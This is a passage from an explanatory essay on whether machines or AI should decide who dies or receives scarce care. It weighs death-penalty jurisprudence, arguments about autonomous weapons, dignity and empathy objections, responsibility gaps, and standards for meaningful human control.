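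Blackmun replied in his dissent that the two stages reduce the number of people exposed to arbitrary sentencing but do not protect those who remain. Suppose the criteria leave 200 eligible murderers whose crimes are equally grave, half with white victims and half with Black victims. Juries spare 70 of those with white victims and 90 of those with Black victims. Each was spared as an act of mercy, yet a murderer is three times as likely to be sentenced to death if his victim was white.

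Stewart objected in *Furman* that others who were just as guilty as the condemned men had escaped death sentences. His objection applies even if all 200 deserve death and only 40 receive it, though someone who thinks they all deserve it may see no injustice to the 40. One-way discretion prevents the state from killing people outside the eligible group, but it doesn't ensure equal treatment within it.

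If Baldus was right that the effect of race disappears in the worst cases, a state could remove much of the inequality by allowing the death penalty only in those cases. Georgia's list of eligible murders was far broader. It included any killing for money and any murder that was "outrageously or wantonly vile", a phrase that jurors could apply to many murders. Prosecutors can also decline to seek death in eligible cases, and the table shows large racial differences before any jury has chosen a sentence.

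### Which facts count, and who may add one

A rule treats cases alike only in the features it lists. North Carolina's law set the same sentence for everyone convicted of first-degree murder, whether they fired, waited in the car or acted under threat. So the argument over consistency is about which features should count and who may add one. Under the Court's rulings, the legislature must set out the grounds for eligibility in advance, while the defendant may raise new grounds for mercy at the hearing. Harlan gave the reason in 1971: "no list of circumstances would ever be really complete". Meehl's broken-leg example raises the same difficulty, but there someone could later check whether the professor went to the cinema, whereas no later event shows whether a person deserved to die.

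A language model could read the trial record, school reports and medical history, so it would not share the mandatory statute's main defect. An auditor could also give it McCleskey's file, change only the officer's race and see whether the recommendation changed, which nobody can do with a jury. The model might well fail this test, given the biases that earlier tests found. Deleting race from the file would not be enough, because many other facts correlate with race, as the trial judge noted of Baldus's data.

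But a decision-maker can take in more facts without giving them the right effect. Penry's jurors heard about his childhood but could not act fully on what they heard. Abuse may make a man less to blame and also more likely to be violent again. A model built to predict violence would count the abuse against him, so more detail about it could make the result worse. A model trained on past sentences would learn what juries did, including any tendency to value white victims more.

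More facts also make consistency harder to check. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations, while Baldus had just over 2,000 cases. Hardly any two defendants would match on all twenty, so an auditor checking whether the model treated like cases alike would first have to decide which differences mattered. The auditor couldn't rely on the model's weights to decide this, because the audit is meant to test those weights. Blackmun's conflict would remain, but it would be harder to see in the model than in a short statute.

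The rulings are strong evidence against using a short, fixed list to decide who dies, but weaker evidence against using a machine that can respond to unforeseen reasons, because the justices were comparing juries with statutes. The official summary of *McCleskey* refers to "uniquely human judgments that defy codification", but the Court had no such machine to consider. The majority also described a jury's sentence as reflecting the conscience of the community. This concerns who has the standing to decide, which a model would not gain by having more information about the case. Whether dignity or empathy also requires a human judge is a philosophical question.

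A state could use a program to review death sentences without letting it choose who receives them. When Georgia's highest court reviewed McCleskey's sentence, it cited 13 broadly similar murders to show that the death penalty was not disproportionate. A program could search thousands of cases, including those that ended in prison sentences, and flag death sentences that looked unusually harsh. If judges could use the results only to reduce a sentence, the program's mistakes could not lead to the execution of anyone a jury had spared. Those mistakes could still make mercy unequal if the program flagged death sentences more often when the victim was Black.

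## Philosophical arguments for and against leaving the decision to a machine

Only some objections to machine judgement would disappear if machines made fewer mistakes. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, identify the others by imagining an autonomous weapon that wins a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and its own side. If an objection still counts against using this weapon, they call it deontological, meaning that it rests on moral limits on how we may pursue good results. The objection that a weapon cannot tell a farmer from a fighter is not deontological, because the imagined weapon can tell them apart.

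Philosophers developed most of the arguments below with war in mind. Some of them work better in hospitals or courts.

### Fewer wrongful deaths

The best-known argument in favour of machines comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article based mainly on a book he published in 2009. He proposed building weapons that would behave better than soldiers. In outline:

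1. If armies are going to fight, they should fight in the way that kills the fewest people wrongly.
2. Autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so kill fewer people wrongly.
3. Armies should therefore develop such weapons, and use them once they outperform soldiers.

Arkin gave several reasons to expect robots to behave better than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It could combine reports from more sensors than a soldier can follow. It need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, the tendency to fit new information to an expected scenario, which Navy doctors suspected aboard the Vincennes. It could also report crimes by the soldiers it works beside.

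Arkin took his evidence of how humans behave from a 2006 report on American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Arkin did not expect robots to behave perfectly. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, which supports him, also requires only that they do better than the average soldier.

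The survey's alarming 10% covers troops who needlessly damaged property or who hit or kicked a civilian, so it does not measure wrongful killing. Several of the wrongful shootings described earlier began with a mistake about who or what the target was, which calm alone would not have corrected. Arkin listed distinguishing fighters from civilians among the problems he had not solved, and wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. Software has improved greatly since then, but the combat cases still give no rate of wrongful killing for autonomous weapons to compare with the rate for soldiers.

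In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi call the claim that machines can decide better because people so often decide badly the "Awful Human Argument". But people's failings do not show how well a machine would perform, or that it has to act alone. Like an autonomous weapon, a drone pilot thousands of miles from the battlefield has no need to shoot first. For many missions, it is therefore fairer to compare the weapon with a remotely piloted drone than with a frightened infantryman. Arkin could reply that distance is also dangerous, since he worries that it numbs people to killing.

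A more accurate weapon can still kill more people by mistake if its owner uses it more often. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) gives the example of a soldier who picks a wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. In 100 attacks, the soldier makes 20 mistakes and the machine makes five. But if the machine is so cheap and so safe for its owner that the army launches 500 attacks, it makes 25. Total mistakes rise whenever the number of attacks grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, which is four here. The increase in Israeli targets described earlier would cancel out a far greater gain in accuracy than this.

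Some critics expect leaders to start wars more readily when none of their own soldiers can die. An article on E-International Relations calls such claims "hard to believe", and Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, argues that autonomous weapons could lead to fewer and less deadly wars. A defender of Arkin can add that commanders are to blame for needless attacks, whatever weapon they use. Still, a parliament deciding whether to buy the weapon has to consider the attacks it will make possible. The objection hardly applies in intensive care, since making predictions easier does not put more patients on ventilators.

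### Moral judgement without rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that no improvement in technology could answer. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out one of them in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

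Philosophers such as John McDowell thought that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Justice Harlan said much the same about lists of reasons for a death sentence. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a military example. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy fighter whom the law allows soldiers to attack, but miss a reason for sparing him.

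The weaker step is the claim that a machine needs the moral rules. Programs can instead learn from cases, through training that adjusts them until their answers fit a large set of examples. Philosophical Disquisitions made this reply in 2015, and language models have since made it more persuasive, because they produce answers to moral questions for which nobody wrote a rule.

A learning program does not need rules in the sense of moral principles that someone could write down. It still runs on step-by-step arithmetic, but Arandjelović points out that the brain obeys the laws of physics too. If "rules" means any process that follows fixed laws, human judgement may well be such a process, and the argument would rule out people along with machines.

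None of this shows that such a program judges well. Some models in the earlier tests changed their answers when someone relabelled the options, so they had not learned what McDowell thought a good person sees. Wood and Rebera argue that no designer could train a system on every factor that might bear on a killing. No soldier has met every factor either, but he may know something useful from the rest of his life, as Petrov did. Tests can examine how far a model can do the same, so this objection weakens if machines improve.

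Arandjelović gives another reason why moral judgement resists rules, which is that people are inconsistent. The kidney experiments confirm that they are. But inconsistency cannot be the whole explanation, because even a perfectly consistent person could respond to more features of a case than any list contains.

An army may not need a machine with general moral judgement. Arandjelović describes a proposal by the philosopher Susanne Burri, in which a conscientious commander sends the machine only where she already knows enough to be confident that the killing will be permissible. The commander therefore makes the moral judgement beforehand. This suits a warship that shoots down missiles at sea, but works much less well in a town. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that a fighter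 may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires.

### Killing for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also had an objection about motives:

1. A person who kills in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, which a machine does not have.
3. So a machine that kills does not meet a condition for killing rightly, even if it always picks the right target.

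Suppose a racist joins the army because the enemy belongs to a people he hates, but he obeys every order and every law of war. Many people would still object to sending him, and they cannot be objecting to the results of his actions.

It is harder to say how a machine's lack of motive wrongs the person it kills. Someone attacked by a racist can complain of being treated with contempt, but a machine has no contempt for anyone. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the objection, admit that it "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) concludes that it is better to use a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. That seems correct if the weapon chooses its targets as well as the troops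 do.

Arandjelović goes further and argues that machines do have reasons. He defines a reason as any stored knowledge that causes something to act, whether it is stored in brain cells or in software. This definition is so broad that even a thermostat might have a reason for switching on the heating, and people who object to killing by machine are not objecting to a lack of reasons in this sense.

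Results can also outweigh motives. If the soldier errs in 20% of attacks and the machine in 5%, as above, choosing the soldier for his better motives means 15 more wrongly chosen targets in every 100 attacks. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that a large enough improvement could justify using the machine, so their objection would still count against better machines but would not rule them out.

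Motives matter more in court than in a hospital, where a patient has no complaint against a surgeon who cured him for the fee. Jurors who vote for death because they dislike the defendant wrong him, even if another jury would have reached the same sentence for good reasons. There too, the wrong comes from a bad motive, not from the absence of one.

### Choices with no right answer

Some decisions may have no correct answer for a machine to find. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) asks whether scarce treatment should go to the patient who is worst off or to the one who would benefit most. He relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good.

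Suppose one kidney could go to Ana, who is sicker, or to Ben, who would gain more years. We think hard and find neither choice better. If the two were exactly equal, any small advantage would settle the matter. If we are still undecided when Ben would gain one extra month, the options were not equal, and Chang calls them "on a par". Kozlovski argues that a person or a society must then commit itself to a priority. Leaving that choice to a machine would mean giving up the power to decide what kind of person or society to be.

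However, we would be just as undecided if Ana had a slightly better claim and we could not tell. Our indifference to the extra month may show only that we compare patients imprecisely.

Even if Chang is right, people can commit in advance by adopting a public rule and letting a machine apply it. The makers of the British liver score did something like this when they chose to count survival over five years, although the effect on younger patients became known only later. A language model that recommends a patient without such a rule is more troubling, because its priorities come from its training and perhaps nobody chose them. Making the model more accurate would not solve this problem, since no later event could show that its recommendation was right.

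### Dignity

When an autonomous weapon singles out a man, it may be that nobody has thought about him at all. The philosopher Peter Asaro objected to this in 2012, and so did Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, in 2013. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, has developed the objection in several papers. Their arguments differ in detail but have a common core:

1. Whoever kills a person must recognise him as a human being and judge that there is enough reason to kill him.
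2. An autonomous weapon cannot do this, and when it selects the target, nobody else does it either.
3. So killing people with such weapons violates their dignity, even when the law would have let a soldier kill them.

ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) explains that an autonomous weapon responds to a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, and that its user chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place. Gisel says this reduces human beings to data. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that the heads of the two organisations warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Its director for international law, Cordula Droege, asks in Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb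 szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) for a treaty that sets limits, above all on machines that target people.

Dieter Birnbacher and Amanda Sharkey have questioned whether dignity separates autonomous weapons from other weapons. A gunner who fires a shell over a hill does not consider the humanity of the people it will hit, and neither does a terrified soldier who shoots at a movement in the dark. If these killings do not violate the victims' dignity, it is unclear why killing by a machine would. Sharkey advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

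A supporter of the argument can answer that the gunner and the soldier do wrong too. On this view, the soldier could have looked more carefully, and he fell short of a duty that no machine could meet. This answer is consistent, but it condemns much of ordinary warfare, including most long-range bombardment, so anyone who wants to ban only autonomous weapons needs a narrower claim.

Sparrow argues against leaving the decision to a machine, drawing on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, hostility has to be a relation between persons. Sparrow thinks that a sophisticated machine comes between the commander and the person it kills, so that nobody really decides whether that person should die, and the enemy treats him "like vermin". Skerker and colleagues reply with a dilemma whose force Sparrow acknowledges. If the machine is not a moral agent, it is a tool, and it can no more break the relation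 between commander and target than an artillery shell can. If it is a moral agent, it can recognise the target's humanity itself. They add that a weapon that spared all civilians would satisfy one of Nagel's demands better than present methods do.

The dilemma may overlook machines that are neither simple tools nor moral agents. A shell lands roughly where someone aimed it, but software that searches a district for an hour may strike anywhere in it, and its commander may be unable to say who will die or why. But then the objection is about how specific the human decision was, and the decision to lay a landmine is no more specific. Sparrow's *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) notes that an army can mark a minefield and fence it off from civilians. The mines would then kill only enemy soldiers, though nobody would have considered any of them. Anyone who finds nothing wrong with such a minefield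 should doubt the argument from dignity.

Skerker and colleagues propose another basis for the objection. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemies who can understand the value of a life, so a commander cannot pass this permission to a machine. That might explain why a soldier would resent being killed by a robot more than being killed by a person with a rifle. The argument is harder to apply to conscripts, who agreed to nothing, and the researchers set their case aside. If the permission comes from an agreement, soldiers could also agree to let machines attack them, and might well do so if the machines were better at sparing the wounded.

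Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) concedes that the theoretical foundations of the case against autonomous weapons are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but finds them strong enough to support a ban. The replies above support the concession more than the ban. They still leave a reason to have a person decide about particular people where possible, even if machines never made a mistake.

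### Judges who could be judged

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected arguments about machine error to wear thin as machines improved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they offered an argument about equality between citizens:

1. In a democracy, citizens should judge one another as equals.
2. They do so only if those who judge could themselves face the same kind of judgement.
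3. A machine cannot stand trial, go to prison or die.
4. So a machine should not judge citizens, however accurate it is.

The main example is the criminal jury. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she might have been on trial and he might have been on the jury.

It is unclear how likely the reversal has to be. A prosperous juror has almost no chance of facing a capital charge, and the Georgia figures suggest that being open to judgement themselves did not make jurors even-handed. Many human judges do not meet the requirement if the reversal must be a real prospect, while a bare possibility may not make anyone more careful. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that reversibility matters for more than the care it encourages, because a juror, unlike a machine, has the same standing as the defendant whether or not she thinks about it.

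A more direct reply is that the people who adopt a sentencing program would also be subject to it. The legislators who voted for it and the engineers who built it could face it as defendants, so citizens would remain equals in making the rule. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh makes a related argument for autonomous weapons. He argues that we have to accept people with their biases, but we could build robots that enforce the law without bias, which he thinks would perfect the rule of law.

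The disagreement is therefore about when equality matters. If it matters only when citizens make the law, a machine could apply the law for them, but if it also matters when someone decides what the law means for a particular defendant, a person has to make that decision. As the American courts discovered, no sentencing law has settled every case in advance, so some cases always require a decision about what the law means. This makes role reversal a serious argument against letting a machine impose death sentences.

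The argument from shared vulnerability is weaker for drone strikes and medical prognosis. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger from the man on his screen, so the argument would count against remote control as much as against autonomy. A doctor, unlike a program, will one day be a patient, but a prognosis is not a judgment of what the patient deserves, so the patient can reasonably prefer whichever prognosis is more accurate.

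### Empathy as a brake

Both sides of the debate about autonomous weapons cite machines' lack of emotion. In Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars*, Yves Daccord, then the ICRC's director-general, objects that machines lack compassion, while supporters of the weapons reply that machines also lack fear and vengeance. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities people need to make moral decisions, such as empathy.

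During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because seeing the man in that state made him feel empathy. He added that he was a poor shot and was mainly thinking about getting back to his own trench. The man was a lawful target, so a weapon that followed the laws of war perfectly could have killed him.

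The political version of the argument is that replacing soldiers with machines would remove a check on massacre. A ruler who wants to kill large numbers of his own people needs many soldiers to do it. Soldiers sometimes refuse because they feel for the crowd in front of them, whereas a machine without feelings will obey whoever controls it.

Some soldiers have famously refused orders to act against protesters. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment mutinied when ordered out against demonstrators, though they had fired on a crowd the day before. Other regiments joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters, but the army went in under another commander. Empathy was not the only possible motive for these refusals, since soldiers may also refuse because they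 fear punishment later or expect the government to fall.

Engineers could program a machine to refuse illegal orders, and fear would not make it obey them. But a government that controlled the software could remove the restriction, perhaps with the help of a few technicians, whereas it would have to persuade or frighten each regiment of human soldiers. Making machines better at identifying targets would not remove this risk, because a machine could carry out a massacre exactly as ordered without making a targeting error.

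Arkin treats reluctance to kill as a shortcoming. He cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at the enemy during an engagement, though 80% had had the chance. Historians dispute the figure, but if it is even roughly right, many soldiers held back from killing armed enemies, a restraint that an army of machines would lack.

### Empathy and the waiting list

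Empathy looks much less attractive when someone has to divide scarce help. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested this in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995). Students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fatally ill ten-year-old on the waiting list of a charity that tried to improve the lives of dying children. The researchers asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. The students then unexpectedly got the chance to move her to the top of the list, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer.

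About three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings moved her up the list, compared with about a third of the others. The interview and the list were the same for everyone, so the difference came from the instruction to empathise. A program that ranked children only by need and waiting time would have left her where she was.

The experiment is limited because Sheri and the list were invented and the students had heard from only one child. A hospital could ask its staff to imagine every child on the list, which might make them fairer, although nobody can feel equally for several hundred people. A third of the detached students also moved Sheri up the list, so detachment did not guarantee fairness. Nobody would set up such a charity or list without first caring about sick children.

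Empathy is a better guide when it stops someone from killing than when it decides who gets a kidney. Sparing a crowd usually takes nothing from anyone with an equal claim, whereas moving Sheri up the list disadvantages a child whom the student never hears. But sparing one person can also harm others. The enemy whom Orwell spared might have killed one of Orwell's friends the next day, and a jury's mercy to one murderer can be unfair to the next. Burri, whom Arandjelović quotes, thinks it best that a soldier feels the weight of killing and acts with empathy, but only where the risk to him is very small.

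### How much the remaining objections weigh

If machines were shown to kill fewer people wrongly than humans do, Arkin's argument would have the evidence it now lacks, and the claim that machines cannot exercise moral judgement would lose most of its practical importance. The objections about motives, dignity, role reversal and refusal would remain, as would the worry that making killing easier would lead to more of it and the question of who is responsible for the mistakes machines still make.

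People who oppose machine decisions because of motives or dignity have to say how many lives they would give up to keep the decision with humans. If humans wrongly target someone in 20% of attacks and machines do so in 5%, choosing humans means 15 more people are wrongly targeted in every 100 attacks. Those people have dignity too, so it is misleading to describe the choice as one between lives and dignity. If the rates were 5% and 4.9%, dignity could reasonably decide the matter.

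A state can avoid wrongful executions by executing nobody, so it never has to let a machine decide capital cases to prevent them. An intensive care unit has no such option, because the patient may die whatever the doctor decides.

Refusing to let machines decide whom to kill could cost lives, but so could allowing it. Suppose that arming a country's soldiers and police with autonomous weapons would save 1,000 people over 20 years through fewer mistakes, but would also make a massacre of 100,000 more likely. If the chance of the massacre rose by one percentage point, that would cancel the whole gain, since 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a percentage point. This uncertainty is a good reason to be stricter about weapons that could be turned on a crowd than about a warship's missile defences.

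## Whether a human in the loop supplies responsibility

Even a very accurate machine will sometimes kill the wrong person, and that person's family will want to know who is to blame. Many people want a human in the loop for this reason, whether or not the human improves the decision. But giving someone the final say doesn't by itself make it fair to blame them for the result.

"Responsible" has several meanings. A person is blameworthy if she did wrong without a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not her fault. She is liable if the law can punish her or make her pay, and answerable if she owes the people affected an explanation. If a ventilator fails because of a fault that nobody could have found, the hospital may have to explain itself and pay compensation even though nobody deserves blame. Philosophers who write about responsibility for machines are mostly concerned with blame.

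### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning while in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

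Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try him for a war crime.

If the programmer warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army accepted that risk when it sent the aircraft. If the system learns from experience, its choices may no longer reflect what she built into it. Sparrow compares blaming her to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

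Sparrow argues that the more freely a machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame an officer who neither chose the target nor could have predicted it. Commanders are already held responsible for bombs that miss, but that case is different because a bomb does not choose its target.

Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be held responsible either, because we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and nothing we do to a machine would make it suffer. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his commander to control him fully but is too young to bear the full blame. Sparrow also holds that a war is just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

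Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds a similar gap in the law. Once jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, the only human decisions left to judge are those made before launch. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a drone kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. His example is the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, though its operators had meant it to hit propane tanks. The example is weaker than it looks, because a prosecutor could ask whether the operators' decision to send an experimental drone into a city was itself reckless or unlawful.

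### Sharing the blame

Michael Santoro, who would do without a last-minute human override, replies that responsibility can be divided by degree among the people who design, buy and command the system. Suppose a drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. The manufacturer knew the software confused the two at dusk and left this out of the manual. The official who bought the drone skipped testing it in poor light, and the commander sent it into a town at sunset. Each made a decision that a court or a superior can examine, even though none of them chose to hit this bus.

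People can often foresee that a machine will make mistakes without foreseeing any particular one. If a weapon picks a wrong target once in 100 attacks, a commander who orders 1,000 attacks should expect about ten wrong targets. We blame a drunk driver for taking a similar risk, even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. So there is a complete responsibility gap only when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something nobody had reason to expect. Such cases will happen, but they are a small part of what Sparrow's argument seems to cover.

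Dividing the blame can also leave nobody accountable. The manufacturer can blame the army's choice of location, the army can blame the manufacturer's test results, and each person's share may be too small for a court to punish. After the Patriot shootings, US Central Command and the Defense Science Board assigned the blame differently. Santoro's answer therefore depends on records of who knew what, and on somebody having the power to demand them.

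Peter Königs is less worried about closing the gap. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he challenges those who fear gaps to specify when one occurs. He is also unconvinced by two reasons for concern, that gaps will have bad consequences and that they break a moral rule of war.

On the roads, he seems right about the consequences. A state can make a driverless taxi company pay for every injury its cars cause, without proving that anyone was at fault. This compensates victims and gives the company a reason to make its cars safer. Such a scheme is harder to arrange in war, because victims often live in an enemy state and cannot easily sue the government that attacked them. Fear of prosecution may then be one of the few personal reasons a commander has to be careful.

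Sparrow's moral rule can't require someone to be blameworthy for every wrongful death, since people already die in wars through accidents that are nobody's fault. He needs the narrower rule that an army must not create a new kind of killing that it knows in advance nobody will answer for. That rule is more plausible, but an army could satisfy it by making a commander answer for every machine she sends out, if she has enough information and authority for this to be fair.

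John Danaher goes further and argues, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. If a doctor must choose between Ana and Ben, the kidney patients in the earlier example, she may feel guilty for years about a choice that had no good answer. Danaher says people cope with such choices by pretending that nothing valuable was lost, passing the choice to somebody else, or making it themselves and living with the distress. A machine lets them pass the choice on without burdening another person.

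This is a humane argument for some hospital decisions, though a lottery would relieve the doctor just as well, without a hidden preference for one kind of patient. The people who write the allocation rule still have to answer for its priorities. The argument fails where careful work could find a better answer, because an officer who feels no responsibility for a strike has less reason to find out who lives in the house.

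### When the reviewer takes the blame

Putting a person in the loop may not close the responsibility gap as easily as it seems to, because the person who approved the decision and is expected to answer for it may have had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such an operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame for an accident, and this protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it.

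One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but firing or blaming pilots would not change the part automation played. Airlines had used it so heavily that pilots got little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and the autopilot returned control when the instruments were least reliable.

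A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 only partly fits her description. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that the software's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. Uber had recently cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

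Vasquez could have watched the road, so it was fair to give her some of the blame. But Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours in a car that hardly ever needed her, and people are predictably bad at this. The company could have foreseen that some safety driver would eventually look away at the wrong moment, just as the commander above could foresee her ten mistaken attacks.

Ben Green found the same reliance on human reviewers in government. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. In terms of the review formula given earlier, officials assume that a reviewer will catch many errors and rarely overturn a correct decision, but they don't measure either rate.

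Green's second objection is that these policies make questionable programs look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. The program then stays in use with its faults, and front-line staff take the blame for them. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the program at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before a democratic body approves the program. Reviewers don't always fail. The Allegheny hotline workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, and under Green's rule the county could submit those results as evidence.

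Fear of blame can also distort a reviewer's decisions. Suppose a doctor will face ten times as much blame for wrongly overruling a program as for wrongly following it. She protects herself best by overruling it only when she is more than 91% sure that it is wrong (10 ÷ 11, by the threshold formula). If the two errors are equally bad for patients, she should overrule it whenever she is more than 50% sure. When she is between 50% and 91% sure, she will therefore follow advice she thinks is probably wrong. A hospital that wants her independent judgement has to hold her to the same standard for both kinds of error.

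### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners were demanding "meaningful human control" of weapons before anyone had a precise account of it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is her own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if she saw a child has this kind of control even when the road is empty and she doesn't brake.

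Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to systems made up of people and machines, and set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If surrender is a reason not to shoot, the weapon must behave differently when its target surrenders.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who helped to design or use it. She must understand what the system can do, and accept that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

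A person who approves every decision may fail to meet these conditions, while a machine that acts alone may meet them.

If the testimony from Gaza is accurate, the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was in the loop but had little meaningful control. He mainly checked that the target was a man, so his approval hardly depended on whether the man was a fighter. It would also be hard to trace a mistaken strike to him if he didn't know how the program had produced the name or how often it was wrong. It is easier to trace the strikes to the commanders who decided that 20 seconds was enough, provided they knew the error rate or chose not to find out.

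A commander who sets limits in advance can do better without seeing the target. Suppose she reads the results of tests in similar conditions, then lets a drone attack tanks in an empty stretch of desert for one hour. Her reasons for thinking the attack permissible will probably still hold when the drone strikes, but they become less secure with time. If civilian vehicles enter the area at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, over one hour and 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, over ten. If a tank crew climbs out with their hands up, a drone that can't recognise surrender fails the first condition, however carefully she chose the area.

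The doctor with the risk score can meet both conditions most easily. She can respond to what she sees at the bedside and what the family tells her, and if she knows which patients the score handles badly, the decision clearly traces to her. But she must be free in practice to disagree with the score, and she may stop doing so if the hospital requires a two-page justification each time. Meeting the conditions makes her responsible for the decision but does not make her more accurate, so she could be fully responsible for a worse decision.

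Much depends on which reasons count as "relevant". If a weapon responded perfectly to a commander who wanted to kill prisoners, it would not be under meaningful human control in any sense that campaigners want, so his reasons can't count. When the reasons of a designer, a commander and a government conflict, the conditions don't determine whose should prevail. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and someone still has to decide what degree is enough.

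### What the official rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the EU's AI Act and a text that government experts drafted for the UN talks all require some human involvement.

| | Covers | Requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force | US military policy |
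| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI outside the military | People able to understand, override and stop the system | EU law |
| UN experts' text | Lethal autonomous weapons | Human control and judgement, so that users comply with the laws of war | Not binding |

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build each weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" quoted earlier. According to the department's summary, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must also do so with appropriate care and follow the laws of war. A commander can therefore satisfy the policy by setting limits in advance. That is reasonable for missile defence, but the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much time or understanding an officer needs.

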